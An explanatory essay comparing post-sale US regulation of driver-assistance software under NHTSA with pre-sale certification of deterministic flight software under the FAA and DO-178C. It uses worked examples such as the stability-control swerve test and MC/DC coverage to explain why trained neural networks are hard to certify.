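# Regulating driver-assistance systems after release, compared with certifying deterministic technologies before release

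## Checking a machine before sale and correcting it after sale

A driver-assistance system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver constantly supervises it. In the United States, a manufacturer may sell one without first proving to the government that it is safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, intervenes after sale if crashes or complaints suggest a problem. European governments require proof of safety before sale, as both they and the United States do for airliners. This difference matters more than it used to because the usual ways of proving a machine safe start from its written rules, and many newer driver-assistance systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead.

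### Two regimes and one tyre

Pre-deployment certification requires someone with authority to accept proof that a product is safe before its maker may sell it or an owner may use it. Under post-deployment regulation, the maker may sell first, and the regulator acts on what happens in use. The same kind of product, such as an ordinary car tyre, can be regulated either way.

Before a company can sell a new tyre in Europe, a national authority must check that samples of the design pass technical tests. European countries have agreed on these tests mostly through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. An approved tyre has a capital E on its sidewall and a number for the country that approved it. Lawyers call this type approval, because the authority approves a type, or design, and the approval covers every tyre built to it. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance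 of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) explains that whole cars also go through type approval, in which a national authority certifies each model against the safety standards. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has approved Tesla's driver-assistance system before sale.

In the United States, no official inspects a tyre before it goes on sale. Under a system called self-certification, the maker decides whether the tyre meets the federal standard and marks the sidewall with the letters DOT, for Department of Transportation, although the department has not approved it. The mark is still a legal declaration. The federal statute *Certification of compliance* (2020), in the U.S. Code, prohibits a maker from issuing the certificate if reasonable care would have shown it to be false or misleading. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may later test the tyre against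 the standard, and it publishes its test procedures so that makers know in advance what an inspector would do.

American law therefore sets a rule that applies before sale but does not require official approval. This may not matter much for a tyre, because the standard is precise, the test is cheap, and a maker that cheats runs a real risk of being caught. The lack of official approval matters more where there is no precise standard.

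Neither the United States nor Europe regulates all products the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, then the manufacturing process, then each aircraft, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical data before a company can sell an implantable medical device. In Europe, makers of low-risk medical products comparable to surgical gloves certify their own goods. Borson and Xu attribute such differences to path dependence, the tendency of institutions to stay on a course because switching is costly, even when another would be better. They expect regulators to treat self-driving cars as cars and medical software as a medical device, rather than build one regime for all autonomous machines. American driver assistance has followed that pattern so far, since it came under a law that Congress wrote for cars without software.

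### The American law of 1966

That law, the U.S. Congress' *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* (1966), gave the federal government two tools: safety standards and a procedure for defects.

A safety standard is a minimum level of performance for a vehicle or part, which the government must state in objective terms. Once a standard takes effect, nobody may make for sale, sell or import a new product it covers unless the product conforms. Congress set civil penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series, and gave inspectors the right to enter factories and examine records. The government had to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the Act became law, and base them on existing standards.

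The defect procedure dealt with dangers that regulators had not foreseen when they wrote the standards. Congress defined motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury when accidents happen. It defined a defect just as broadly, to include any defect in performance, construction, components or materials. A maker that found a safety-related defect had to write to the first buyers by certified mail, describing the fault, the danger and the repair. The government could also find a defect itself and, after hearing the maker's side, direct the maker to send the letters.

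Owners got little more than the letter under the 1966 Act, which made manufacturers buy back or repair faulty cars still on dealers' lots but did not make them pay for repairs to cars already sold. The U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) required manufacturers to repair sold cars free of charge, replace them, or refund the price less depreciation. If a repair was still inadequate 60 days after the owner brought the car in, the law presumed that the manufacturer had taken too long and required a replacement or a refund. The core duty to remedy defects without charge remains in the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*. A modern recall combines notice with a free remedy, which for software is often an update that doesn't require a visit to a garage.

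The system has a good record on road deaths. In early 2021, James C. Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, noted that US traffic deaths had fallen from 4.74 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 to 1.1 in 2019, which he credited partly to driving laws and changed habits. NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies and the standards associated with them saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. That number is large even after allowing for the fact that the agency was assessing its own work. But it comes from seat belts, airbags, steering columns and similar parts, whose required performance an engineer can write down and a laboratory can measure, so it is weak evidence about software that drives.

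Most such software falls into a gap in the 1966 design. The ban on sale in the U.S. Code (2009) applies only where there is "an applicable motor vehicle safety standard". If a carmaker writes software that changes lanes and no standard covers lane changing, the maker has nothing extra to certify and may ship the software as soon as it is finished. If the software later steers cars into barriers, NHTSA can still act, because the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* makes a safety defect and a breach of a standard separate grounds for a recall. A safety defect is a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA can order the maker to remedy it after an investigation.

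Owens wrote that the standards cover only "a relatively small part" of a vehicle. The rest is subject to the general rule against unreasonable risk, which NHTSA has long held applies to automation. In an April 2016 draft, NHTSA described its enforcement authority as "general and flexible", and that September it issued final guidance on how the authority applies to automated safety technologies, including fully self-driving vehicles.

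Owens also defended this order of events, arguing that regulation has to wait until a technology matures because a standard needs a test that anyone with the equipment can repeat, and nobody can write such a test while the design is still changing. The agency had learned this by requiring airbags before it knew enough about them. Early airbags killed or seriously injured many people, women in particular, who sat too close to the steering wheel. This is a good argument against forcing every maker to fit an immature part, but a weaker one for letting one maker sell such a part to anyone who wants it, since the harm came from exposing the public to airbags before anyone understood them well.

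### Driver assistance and automated driving

The 1966 law assumed a human driver, and much still depends on how much of the driving is left to the human. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and NHTSA has adopted the scale. This account follows the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

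At Level 0, the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature continuously helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system helps with both. Lane centring holds the car in its lane while adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. "Driver-assistance system" here means a Level 2 system.

Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which drive without needing a human to pay attention. A Level 3 system drives itself only in set conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person behind the wheel must take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its operating area, and robotaxi companies run such systems in several American cities. A Level 5 system would work everywhere, but no company was selling one in March 2026.

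The levels are based on who is responsible for the driving, not on how well the system drives. Software that handles city traffic for an hour without a correction is still Level 2 if the maker tells the driver to keep watching. A car with a supervising driver keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet the existing American standards, many of which assume those controls. A company that leaves them out needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. As of March 2026 it had granted one to a maker of automated vehicles. So the standards can hold up a car because it has no brake pedal, but there is no standard method for judging how safely a Level 2 system drives. The Congressional Research Service found none for Levels 3 and 4 either.

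### What "deterministic" can mean

People often say that learned software is hard to certify because it is not deterministic. The word "deterministic" here covers three different properties: the same input always gives the same output, someone specified the behaviour in advance, and someone can verify that the machine behaves as it should. A machine can have one of these properties without the others.

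Suppose a seat-belt chime depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether someone is in the seat, whether the belt is buckled, and whether the car is moving. The designer writes one rule, that the chime sounds when the seat is occupied, the belt is unbuckled and the car is moving. The three inputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and an inspector can test them all in a few minutes.

Tyres are not strictly deterministic, because two from the same mould will burst at slightly different pressures. This variation is acceptable because a standard can set a minimum pressure and a laboratory can burst enough samples to be confident that the rest will hold. Regulators have long managed without perfect repeatability by relying on a written requirement and a workable way of checking it.

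A trained neural network has the opposite profile. It is a mathematical function, f(x; w), that turns an input x, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. The w stands for its weights, often many millions of adjustable numbers. In a simple form of training, engineers collect n examples, each an image xᵢ with the right response yᵢ, and a computer searches for weights that make the average error small:

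(1/n) Σ error( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The maker then fixes the weights and installs the network in the car. Because the weights are constant, the same image produces the same steering angle each time. Some chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and some programs deliberately use random numbers, but engineers can usually remove both effects. A network like this does not learn while driving and changes only when the maker sends new weights.

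So the network is repeatable, but nobody specified what it should do beyond the n examples in the formula. For any other image, an inspector has no document that gives the right answer, and no engineer chose the weights that produce the network's answer.

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 different forms, or roughly 10^24,082, so testers can check a network on only a sample of them. To generalise from that sample to untested images, they need some assurance that the network treats similar images in similar ways, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Even a network that always gives the same output for the same input can brake for a parked lorry on one run and not on the next, because the camera never records exactly the same pixels twice.

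An inspector cannot fully check a machine that faces an enormous range of situations when there is no written account of the right response to each. Driving software that has learned from data is in that position. Learning alone does not cause the problem, because if engineers trained a small network to work the seat-belt chime, the inspector could still try all eight combinations. Hand-written programs can also grow too large for anyone to check completely. For the purposes of regulation, a deterministic technology is a machine whose designers wrote down its intended behaviour in advance, so that an inspector can predict each response and check it.

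### The regulator's tasks

Regulating either kind of machine involves roughly the same steps in the same order. Someone writes the requirement, and someone then verifies that the machine meets it. Where no test can cover every situation, the regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough. For driver assistance, that includes deciding how many miles of driving to require and how far to rely on the driver paying attention. The regulator then approves the product, or the maker declares that it complies. After release, the regulator watches for defects, orders a recall when it finds one and checks that the remedy worked. It also has to control changes, because an over-the-air update, which the maker sends wirelessly to cars already on the road, can alter how a whole fleet drives overnight. The last task, choosing between approval before release and correction afterwards, belongs mostly to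 legislatures, which seldom revisit the choice. American carmakers, for example, still certify their own vehicles under a system Congress set up in 1966.

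## Writing a requirement that a test can check

American law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA (2020) explained that, in practice, the agency must find the right thing to measure, set the lowest acceptable value and write a test precise enough to repeat. This is fairly easy for a tyre. It took more work for stability control, and automatic emergency braking is harder still, because the car has to recognise what is in front of it.

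### Objective and practicable

The leading case on objectivity dates from 1972, when Chrysler challenged an early airbag standard. The standard relied on a crash-test dummy, but NHTSA had described the dummy so loosely that two laboratories could each follow the description and get different readings from the same crash. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than on "the subjective opinions of human beings". NHTSA still cites the decision when it explains why a test must give the same result in every laboratory.

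Self-certification depends on requirements that a test can check. A carmaker may base its certificate on simulation or engineering analysis instead of NHTSA's own test, but it can sign honestly only if it can predict the result of that test. No carmaker could predict the result if a standard required only that a car "handle safely" and left the judgement to an examiner.

The meaning of "practicable" comes partly from a failed brake rule. In the 1970s NHTSA required heavy vehicles with air brakes to stop in far shorter distances than existing trucks could manage, without locking their wheels. Makers had to design stronger brakes and, in effect, fit an antilock computer to each axle. The computers proved unreliable, and interference with the early sensors left some trucks with no brakes at all. The Ninth Circuit threw out those requirements because the standard was "neither reasonable nor practicable"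 when it took effect. A stopping distance is about as objective as a requirement can be, but a rule that is easy to check can still make the roads more dangerous.

The law allows NHTSA to require technology that is not yet fully developed. Since its experience with truck brakes and early airbags, however, the agency has mostly preferred to wait until development is finished.

### Stability control

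NHTSA cites electronic stability control as an example of waiting before regulating. The system uses a computer to brake individual wheels when a car begins to spin or to run straight on in a bend. Three carmakers were selling it by 1995, and 29% of model year 2006 vehicles had it before any standard required it, so the agency could study real crashes.

From those crashes, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) estimated that the system cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles, and rollovers in those crashes by 71% and 84%. The agency expected 5,300 to 9,600 fewer deaths a year once every light vehicle had the system. It credited only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the mandate, because makers already planned to fit the system to 71% of vehicles by model year 2011. NHTSA's *Federal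 Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) later estimated smaller reductions for fatal rollovers alone, at 56% for cars, and 74% for light trucks and vans where the rollover was the first event in the crash. Those are still large effects for a device that cost about $111 on top of antilock brakes.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 126 turns the requirement that a car should not spin into numbers. Under NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), testers first measure how sharply each car responds to its steering wheel. While the car travels at 80 km/h, a machine slowly turns the wheel, three times to the left and three times to the right. From these runs, the testers calculate A, the wheel angle that produces a steady sideways acceleration of 0.3 g (0.3 times the acceleration of gravity). They set all later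 steering angles as multiples of A, so that the test is about as severe for a car with slow steering as for one with quick steering.

The car then coasts at 80 km/h while the machine turns the steering wheel in a sine wave, first one way and then the other, at 0.7 cycles per second, holding it still for half a second at the second peak. The whole movement lasts 1/0.7 + 0.5, or about 1.93 seconds. The peak angle is 1.5A on the first run and grows by 0.5A each run until it reaches 6.5A or 270 degrees, whichever is greater, with a ceiling of 300 degrees. If A is 30 degrees, there are 16 runs, from 45 to 270 degrees in steps of 15. The testers then repeat the series, starting in the other direction.

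Most cars without stability control would spin in this manoeuvre. To pass, a car has to stop rotating soon after the wheel is straight again. Engineers measure the rotation as yaw rate, which is how many degrees the car's heading changes each second, and compare it with P, the peak yaw rate after the wheel reverses. The car also has to move far enough sideways, because otherwise a car that barely responded to its steering would pass. In runs at 5A or more, the minimum sideways movement is 1.83 metres for vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 3,500 kg and 1.52 metres for heavier ones.

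Here are invented readings for three light cars, each on a run above 5A:

| Reading | Limit | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yaw rate P (degrees per second) | none | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Yaw rate 1 second after steering ends | at most 35% of P | 12 (24%) | 16 (32%) | 4 (20%) |
| Yaw rate 1.75 seconds after steering ends | at most 20% of P | 4 (8%) | 11 (22%) | 1 (5%) |
| Sideways movement 1.07 seconds after steering begins | at least 1.83 m | 2.30 m | 2.50 m | 1.60 m |
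| Result | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Car 2 is still turning at 11 degrees per second, above the limit of 10. Car 3 is very stable but would probably hit whatever the driver was trying to avoid. A car fails if it has even one bad reading on any run.

Testers use measurements, not their own sense of whether the car felt safe, to decide whether it passes. To keep readings comparable, the standard also specifies the range of air temperature, the maximum wind, the grip of the road surface, the load in the car, how testers warm the tyres and the mathematical filter they apply to the sensor data. The results also help predict how the car will respond to other swerves, because tyre grip and inertia follow known physical laws and engineers wrote the rule by which the computer applies the brakes. A slightly different swerve should therefore normally produce only a slightly different response.

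Even for stability control, NHTSA could not test everything it wanted. It had no repeatable test of how well the system corrects understeer, in which the front wheels lose their grip and the car runs wide, and developing one would have taken several years. The agency instead required suitable equipment, including brakes that the computer can apply to each wheel separately, and let its staff ask for a diagram of the system's logic. Aviation authorities demand the same kind of evidence, in far greater depth, for flight software. Such evidence is useful because people wrote the logic and other people can read it. A diagram of a trained neural network would show how its layers connect, but not which shapes it will identify as pedestrians.

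### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too lightly or not at all. It acts only in emergencies, so it is not a driver-assistance system in the sense used here. But it has to recognise vehicles and people, often with a trained network, and a federal standard covers it, so it is the best available example of how an objective test works for learned perception.

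NHTSA issued the standard, FMVSS No. 127, in 2024. It requires cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. On the test track, a car must stop without touching a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* includes pedestrian tests in the dark because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen then. To make the tests repeatable, the agency specified how the targets look to a camera and how strongly they reflect radar. Other tests check that the car does not brake when nothing is in the way.

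This is as objective as the swerve test, because the car either touches the mannequin or does not. A pass proves that a car running one version of its software stopped for that mannequin, at those speeds and in that light. It is also reasonable evidence about similar crashes, and NHTSA designed the pedestrian tests around the most common crashes. The agency expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It also cites estimates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, that existing systems halve front-to-rear crashes and cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. So a braking system can prevent many crashes even though nobody has listed everything it must recognise.

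A pass is much weaker evidence that the car will notice people who do not look like the mannequin, such as someone kneeling to change a wheel or a child in a bulky costume. Even a small difference in appearance can affect a trained network's output. Makers also know exactly what the mannequin looks like, so they could add thousands of pictures of it to their training data and improve the car's score without making it any better at noticing people.

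False alarms are even harder to test. A few runs on a track cannot show whether a car will brake for a shadow once in 50,000 miles. Such rare errors still matter, because a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. A maker whose car keeps hitting the mannequin can make the system quicker to brake, but the car may then brake more often when it doesn't need to.

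Carmakers must comply with FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have an extra year. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. In 2024 it had considered the technology ready, partly because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the targets in its tests.

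The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected at once. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially puzzling because the Department of Transportation was hurrying automated vehicles, which also use automatic braking, onto the road.

New cars will have automatic brakes whatever happens to the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to fit them to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But the promise covers only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. The delay would postpone a legal minimum for these most dangerous crashes. The history of the truck brakes is a respectable reason for NHTSA to be cautious, though it would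 be a stronger one if the agency already had good figures on false braking.

### Cars without manual controls

No federal standard tests the rest of what driving software does, such as keeping to a lane or deciding when to turn. NHTSA considered a standard for automated driving systems in 2020 and concluded that it was too early to set one. It said an obstacle course could set a baseline, but no course could come close to "replicating the infinite number of driving scenarios" on real roads. Different systems also work in different conditions, so one test might not suit them all, and a software update can change those conditions after certification. The agency worried that a standard based on the wrong measurement would give people false confidence.

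That was still the case in mid-2026. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, noted that NHTSA had yet to propose performance standards for automated driving. In March, after investigating two fatal crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA regulate Level 2 systems. NHTSA had not yet responded, according to another law firm, Covington (2026).

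NHTSA has put more effort into removing requirements that assume a human driver. Its 2026 proposals would exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on gear displays, windscreen defrosters and wipers. Another proposal would change where the tyre label goes, because a car without a driver's seat has no driver's side.

Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that FMVSS No. 135 requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop those requirements for vehicles that only software can drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the standard's stopping distances. Whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment is, in the agency's words, "an independent question". A robotaxi with excellent brakes could meet the brake standard in full even if its software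 failed to notice a cyclist.

The agency soon had to consider an actual car of this kind, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla certified that it meets all applicable federal standards. Commercial service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

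The test for FMVSS 126 uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA took the view that a maker could not certify a car if the agency could not run its own test on it. NHTSA dropped that view in December 2020, so a maker that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may now use other evidence. If a maker used simulation to show that such a car recovers from a swerve, only the form of proof would change and the safety requirement would remain, whereas a maker that decided FMVSS 126 did not apply would not have to show anything about swerves.

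Zoox, another robotaxi company, asked NHTSA in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. To grant one, the agency must generally find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. NHTSA had not decided by mid-2026. Tesla's approach let it start service without such a finding, and the audit concerns Tesla's certification rather than how well the Cybercab drives.

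## Verifying deterministic flight software before release

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft may carry passengers, and it also requires evidence about the aircraft's software. Civil aviation is the most complete example of pre-deployment certification, with checks ranging from the behaviour of the whole aircraft to single lines of code. Engineers list the failures that matter, rank them by severity and give each a permitted probability. The severity then determines how strict the software development process must be.

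The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software on its own. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains that many dangers arise when supposedly separate systems affect each other. In one incident, the slats, which give the wings extra lift, retracted during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched.

### From a failure to a permitted probability

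The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as displaying pitch angle, and ask what would happen if it stopped, gave wrong results or acted when it should not. Wrong results are often worse than none, because a pilot can see that a screen is blank but may believe a false reading.

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) give a sample assessment for an aircraft that lands itself. They classify a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic, but a failure to detect the runway as only major. In their design, the runway detector does not operate the controls directly, and other systems monitor it.

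The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for aircraft makers, defines five severity classes. The last column of the table gives the matching software level, from A (the strictest) to E.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
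| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |

A failure with a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour would occur about once every 114,000 years on a single aircraft flying continuously.

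The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The regulators assumed 100 possible failures for convenience, because adding up the risk from every hazard had proved impractical. The resulting limit for each failure also suits a small fleet better than a large one. Rushby shows that 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, would log about 10⁷ hours. With 100 possible failures, each exactly at the limit, that fleet would have one catastrophe on average. A fleet of 5,000 on the same schedule would have about 50.

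Real airliners do far better than this, partly because the FAA does not rely on the number alone. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. Designers therefore add backups, and the probabilities multiply. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the main part may fail up to once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

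This multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. Failures of pumps and wires can be nearly independent, and engineers can measure how often they happen. Software does not wear out, and an error in it is in every copy from the first flight. If two computers run the same program on the same inputs, they will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second gives no protection against it.

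Testing alone cannot show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Engineers may be able to test every case in a simple system. For a complex one, the FAA instead accepts design assurance, which is evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software. The more severe the possible failure, the more of this evidence the maker needs.

### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for this evidence is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. The FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to gain approval for software. It consists mostly of objectives developers must meet. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts 26 at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Holloway notes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that developers may organise their work as they like and, if the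 authority agrees, replace the activities the standard describes with others.

Take an invented and much simplified example. An aircraft uses reverse thrust to slow down after landing, and its engineers decide that the reversers must stay locked in flight. They turn this into a requirement for the software: release the lock only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and the aircraft is on the ground. A more detailed requirement defines "on the ground" as weight on the left or right main wheels. A programmer then writes a line of code that releases the lock when this expression is true:

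A and (B or C)

A means the pilot has selected reverse, B means there is weight on the left wheels, and C means there is weight on the right wheels.

The developers must be able to trace the links between requirements and code in both directions. A reviewer should be able to start from a requirement and find the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains why it is there. A line left over from an earlier aircraft would have no such requirement, so the developers would have to remove or justify it. Sometimes the design creates a new need, such as ignoring a wheel sensor that briefly flickers. The developers then write an additional requirement. They send it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, as *Explicate ’78* describes (Holloway and Graydon, 2018).

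Tests also have to come from the requirements. A tester works out the right answer from the requirement and then checks whether the program gives it. If the tester took the expected answer from the code, the test would repeat any mistake in the code and could not reveal that the programmer had left out a requirement.

Many Level A objectives require independence, which Ansys, an engineering-software company, describes as checking by someone who did not produce the item. The FAA delegates much of its own oversight to manufacturers' employees whom it has approved. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but points out that these employees may know the system better than an outsider would and that delegation lets the FAA put more people on the job.

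### Four tests instead of eight

At Level A, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false input, and a decision is the whole expression containing one or more conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the result of the decision by itself.

Like the seat-belt chime, the expression A and (B or C) has three conditions and so eight possible combinations. Four of them are enough for MC/DC:

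| Test | A: reverse selected | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Lock released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | False | False | True | No |

Tests 1 and 2 show that weight on the left or right wheels alone is enough to release the lock when the pilot has selected reverse. Test 3 shows that the lock holds when neither set of wheels is on the ground, even if the pilot selects reverse. Test 4 shows that it holds on the ground if the pilot has not selected reverse.

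Comparing pairs of tests establishes the coverage. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in B and give different results, so B independently affects the result. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for C, and tests 2 and 4 show it for A.

These tests catch some likely mistakes. If the programmer forgets the brackets, many programming languages interpret the expression as (A and B) or C. In Test 4, the program would then release the lock without a request from the pilot. The weaker rule for Level B requires only that the whole decision be true in at least one test and false in another. Tests 1 and 3 would satisfy that rule, but a program that checked only the left wheels would pass both.

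Even so, the four tests do not prove that the code is right. They leave four combinations of inputs untried, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules would give the same four results. One of the wrong rules releases the lock when either set of wheels is down but not when both are, which would leave the pilot without reverse thrust in an ordinary landing. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that catching this error takes a test with both inputs true. Any sensible tester working from the requirement would include a landing on both sets of wheels. The tutorial therefore treats coverage as a measure of how thorough the tests are, not as a way of choosing them.

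A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values, but modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs as few as n + 1 tests, so the reduction in tests grows quickly with n. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems. About 81% had only one condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests would take less than half a second.

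Coverage also helps testers find unexplained code. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests run. If a part never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. Rushby adds that the tests can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code itself, so engineers must also write very detailed requirements to meet the coverage rule.

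### How well the method works

By 2011, according to Rushby, nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error. Software-based terrain warnings had also made flying safer by largely ending accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

It is less clear how much the standard contributed to aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what that would mean. Aviation also has experienced manufacturers, careful accident investigators and designs that change slowly, any of which might account for part of the record.

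There is a logical gap too. The limits in the hazard assessment are failure rates, while DO-178C asks for evidence that the software is correct, and it is not obvious how more of the second produces less of the first. Rushby connects them through the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program cannot fail, so in simplified form:

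P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use many random tests to keep its probability of failure low, typically below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely on development good enough to make imperfection very unlikely. Reaching a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ this way would require that no more than one Level A program in a billion have a dangerous flaw.

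Rushby doubts that DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, achieved anything like that. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, which suggested a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ an hour or worse. If ordinary flight testing keeps the last term below 10⁻³, the chance of a dangerous flaw comes to about one in 10,000. This rough estimate seems more believable than one in a billion, and it would still be impressive for software of this size.

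### What certification takes for granted

Certification depends most heavily on a complete specification. DO-178C does not cover whether the requirements are safe, because a separate safety process is supposed to have established that already. Holloway reasons that if the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them must be safe. The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on that condition, and according to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software have come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. In the reverse-thrust example, the software could pass every test against its requirements even if it was a mistake to release the lock with only one set of wheels down. Whether that is safe depends on how aircraft behave when they land in a crosswind, which those tests cannot show.

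People also have to be able to read the code and say what each line is for. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how conventional programmers write explicit instructions to carry out requirements and so control every line. An engineer who reads the condition `A and (B or C)` can see what it does and compare it with the written requirement it came from.

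Another assumption is that engineers can describe the aircraft's surroundings in advance. The FAA expects equipment to work throughout the range of conditions in the approved flight manual, and it requires makers to consider weather only up to the severity established by standards and precedent. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, so crews can mostly follow the paths they are given, whereas nobody clears a city street for a car in this way.

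The safety calculations also rely on trained pilots. A maker may count on the crew to correct a failure if the warning is clear, there is enough time, and the task needs neither exceptional skill nor too much work. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a pilot will make a mistake. Once specialists judge an action reasonable, the analysis can assume the crew will take it. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ may therefore depend on a human response whose probability nobody has estimated. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the assumptions about the pilots' response proved wrong.

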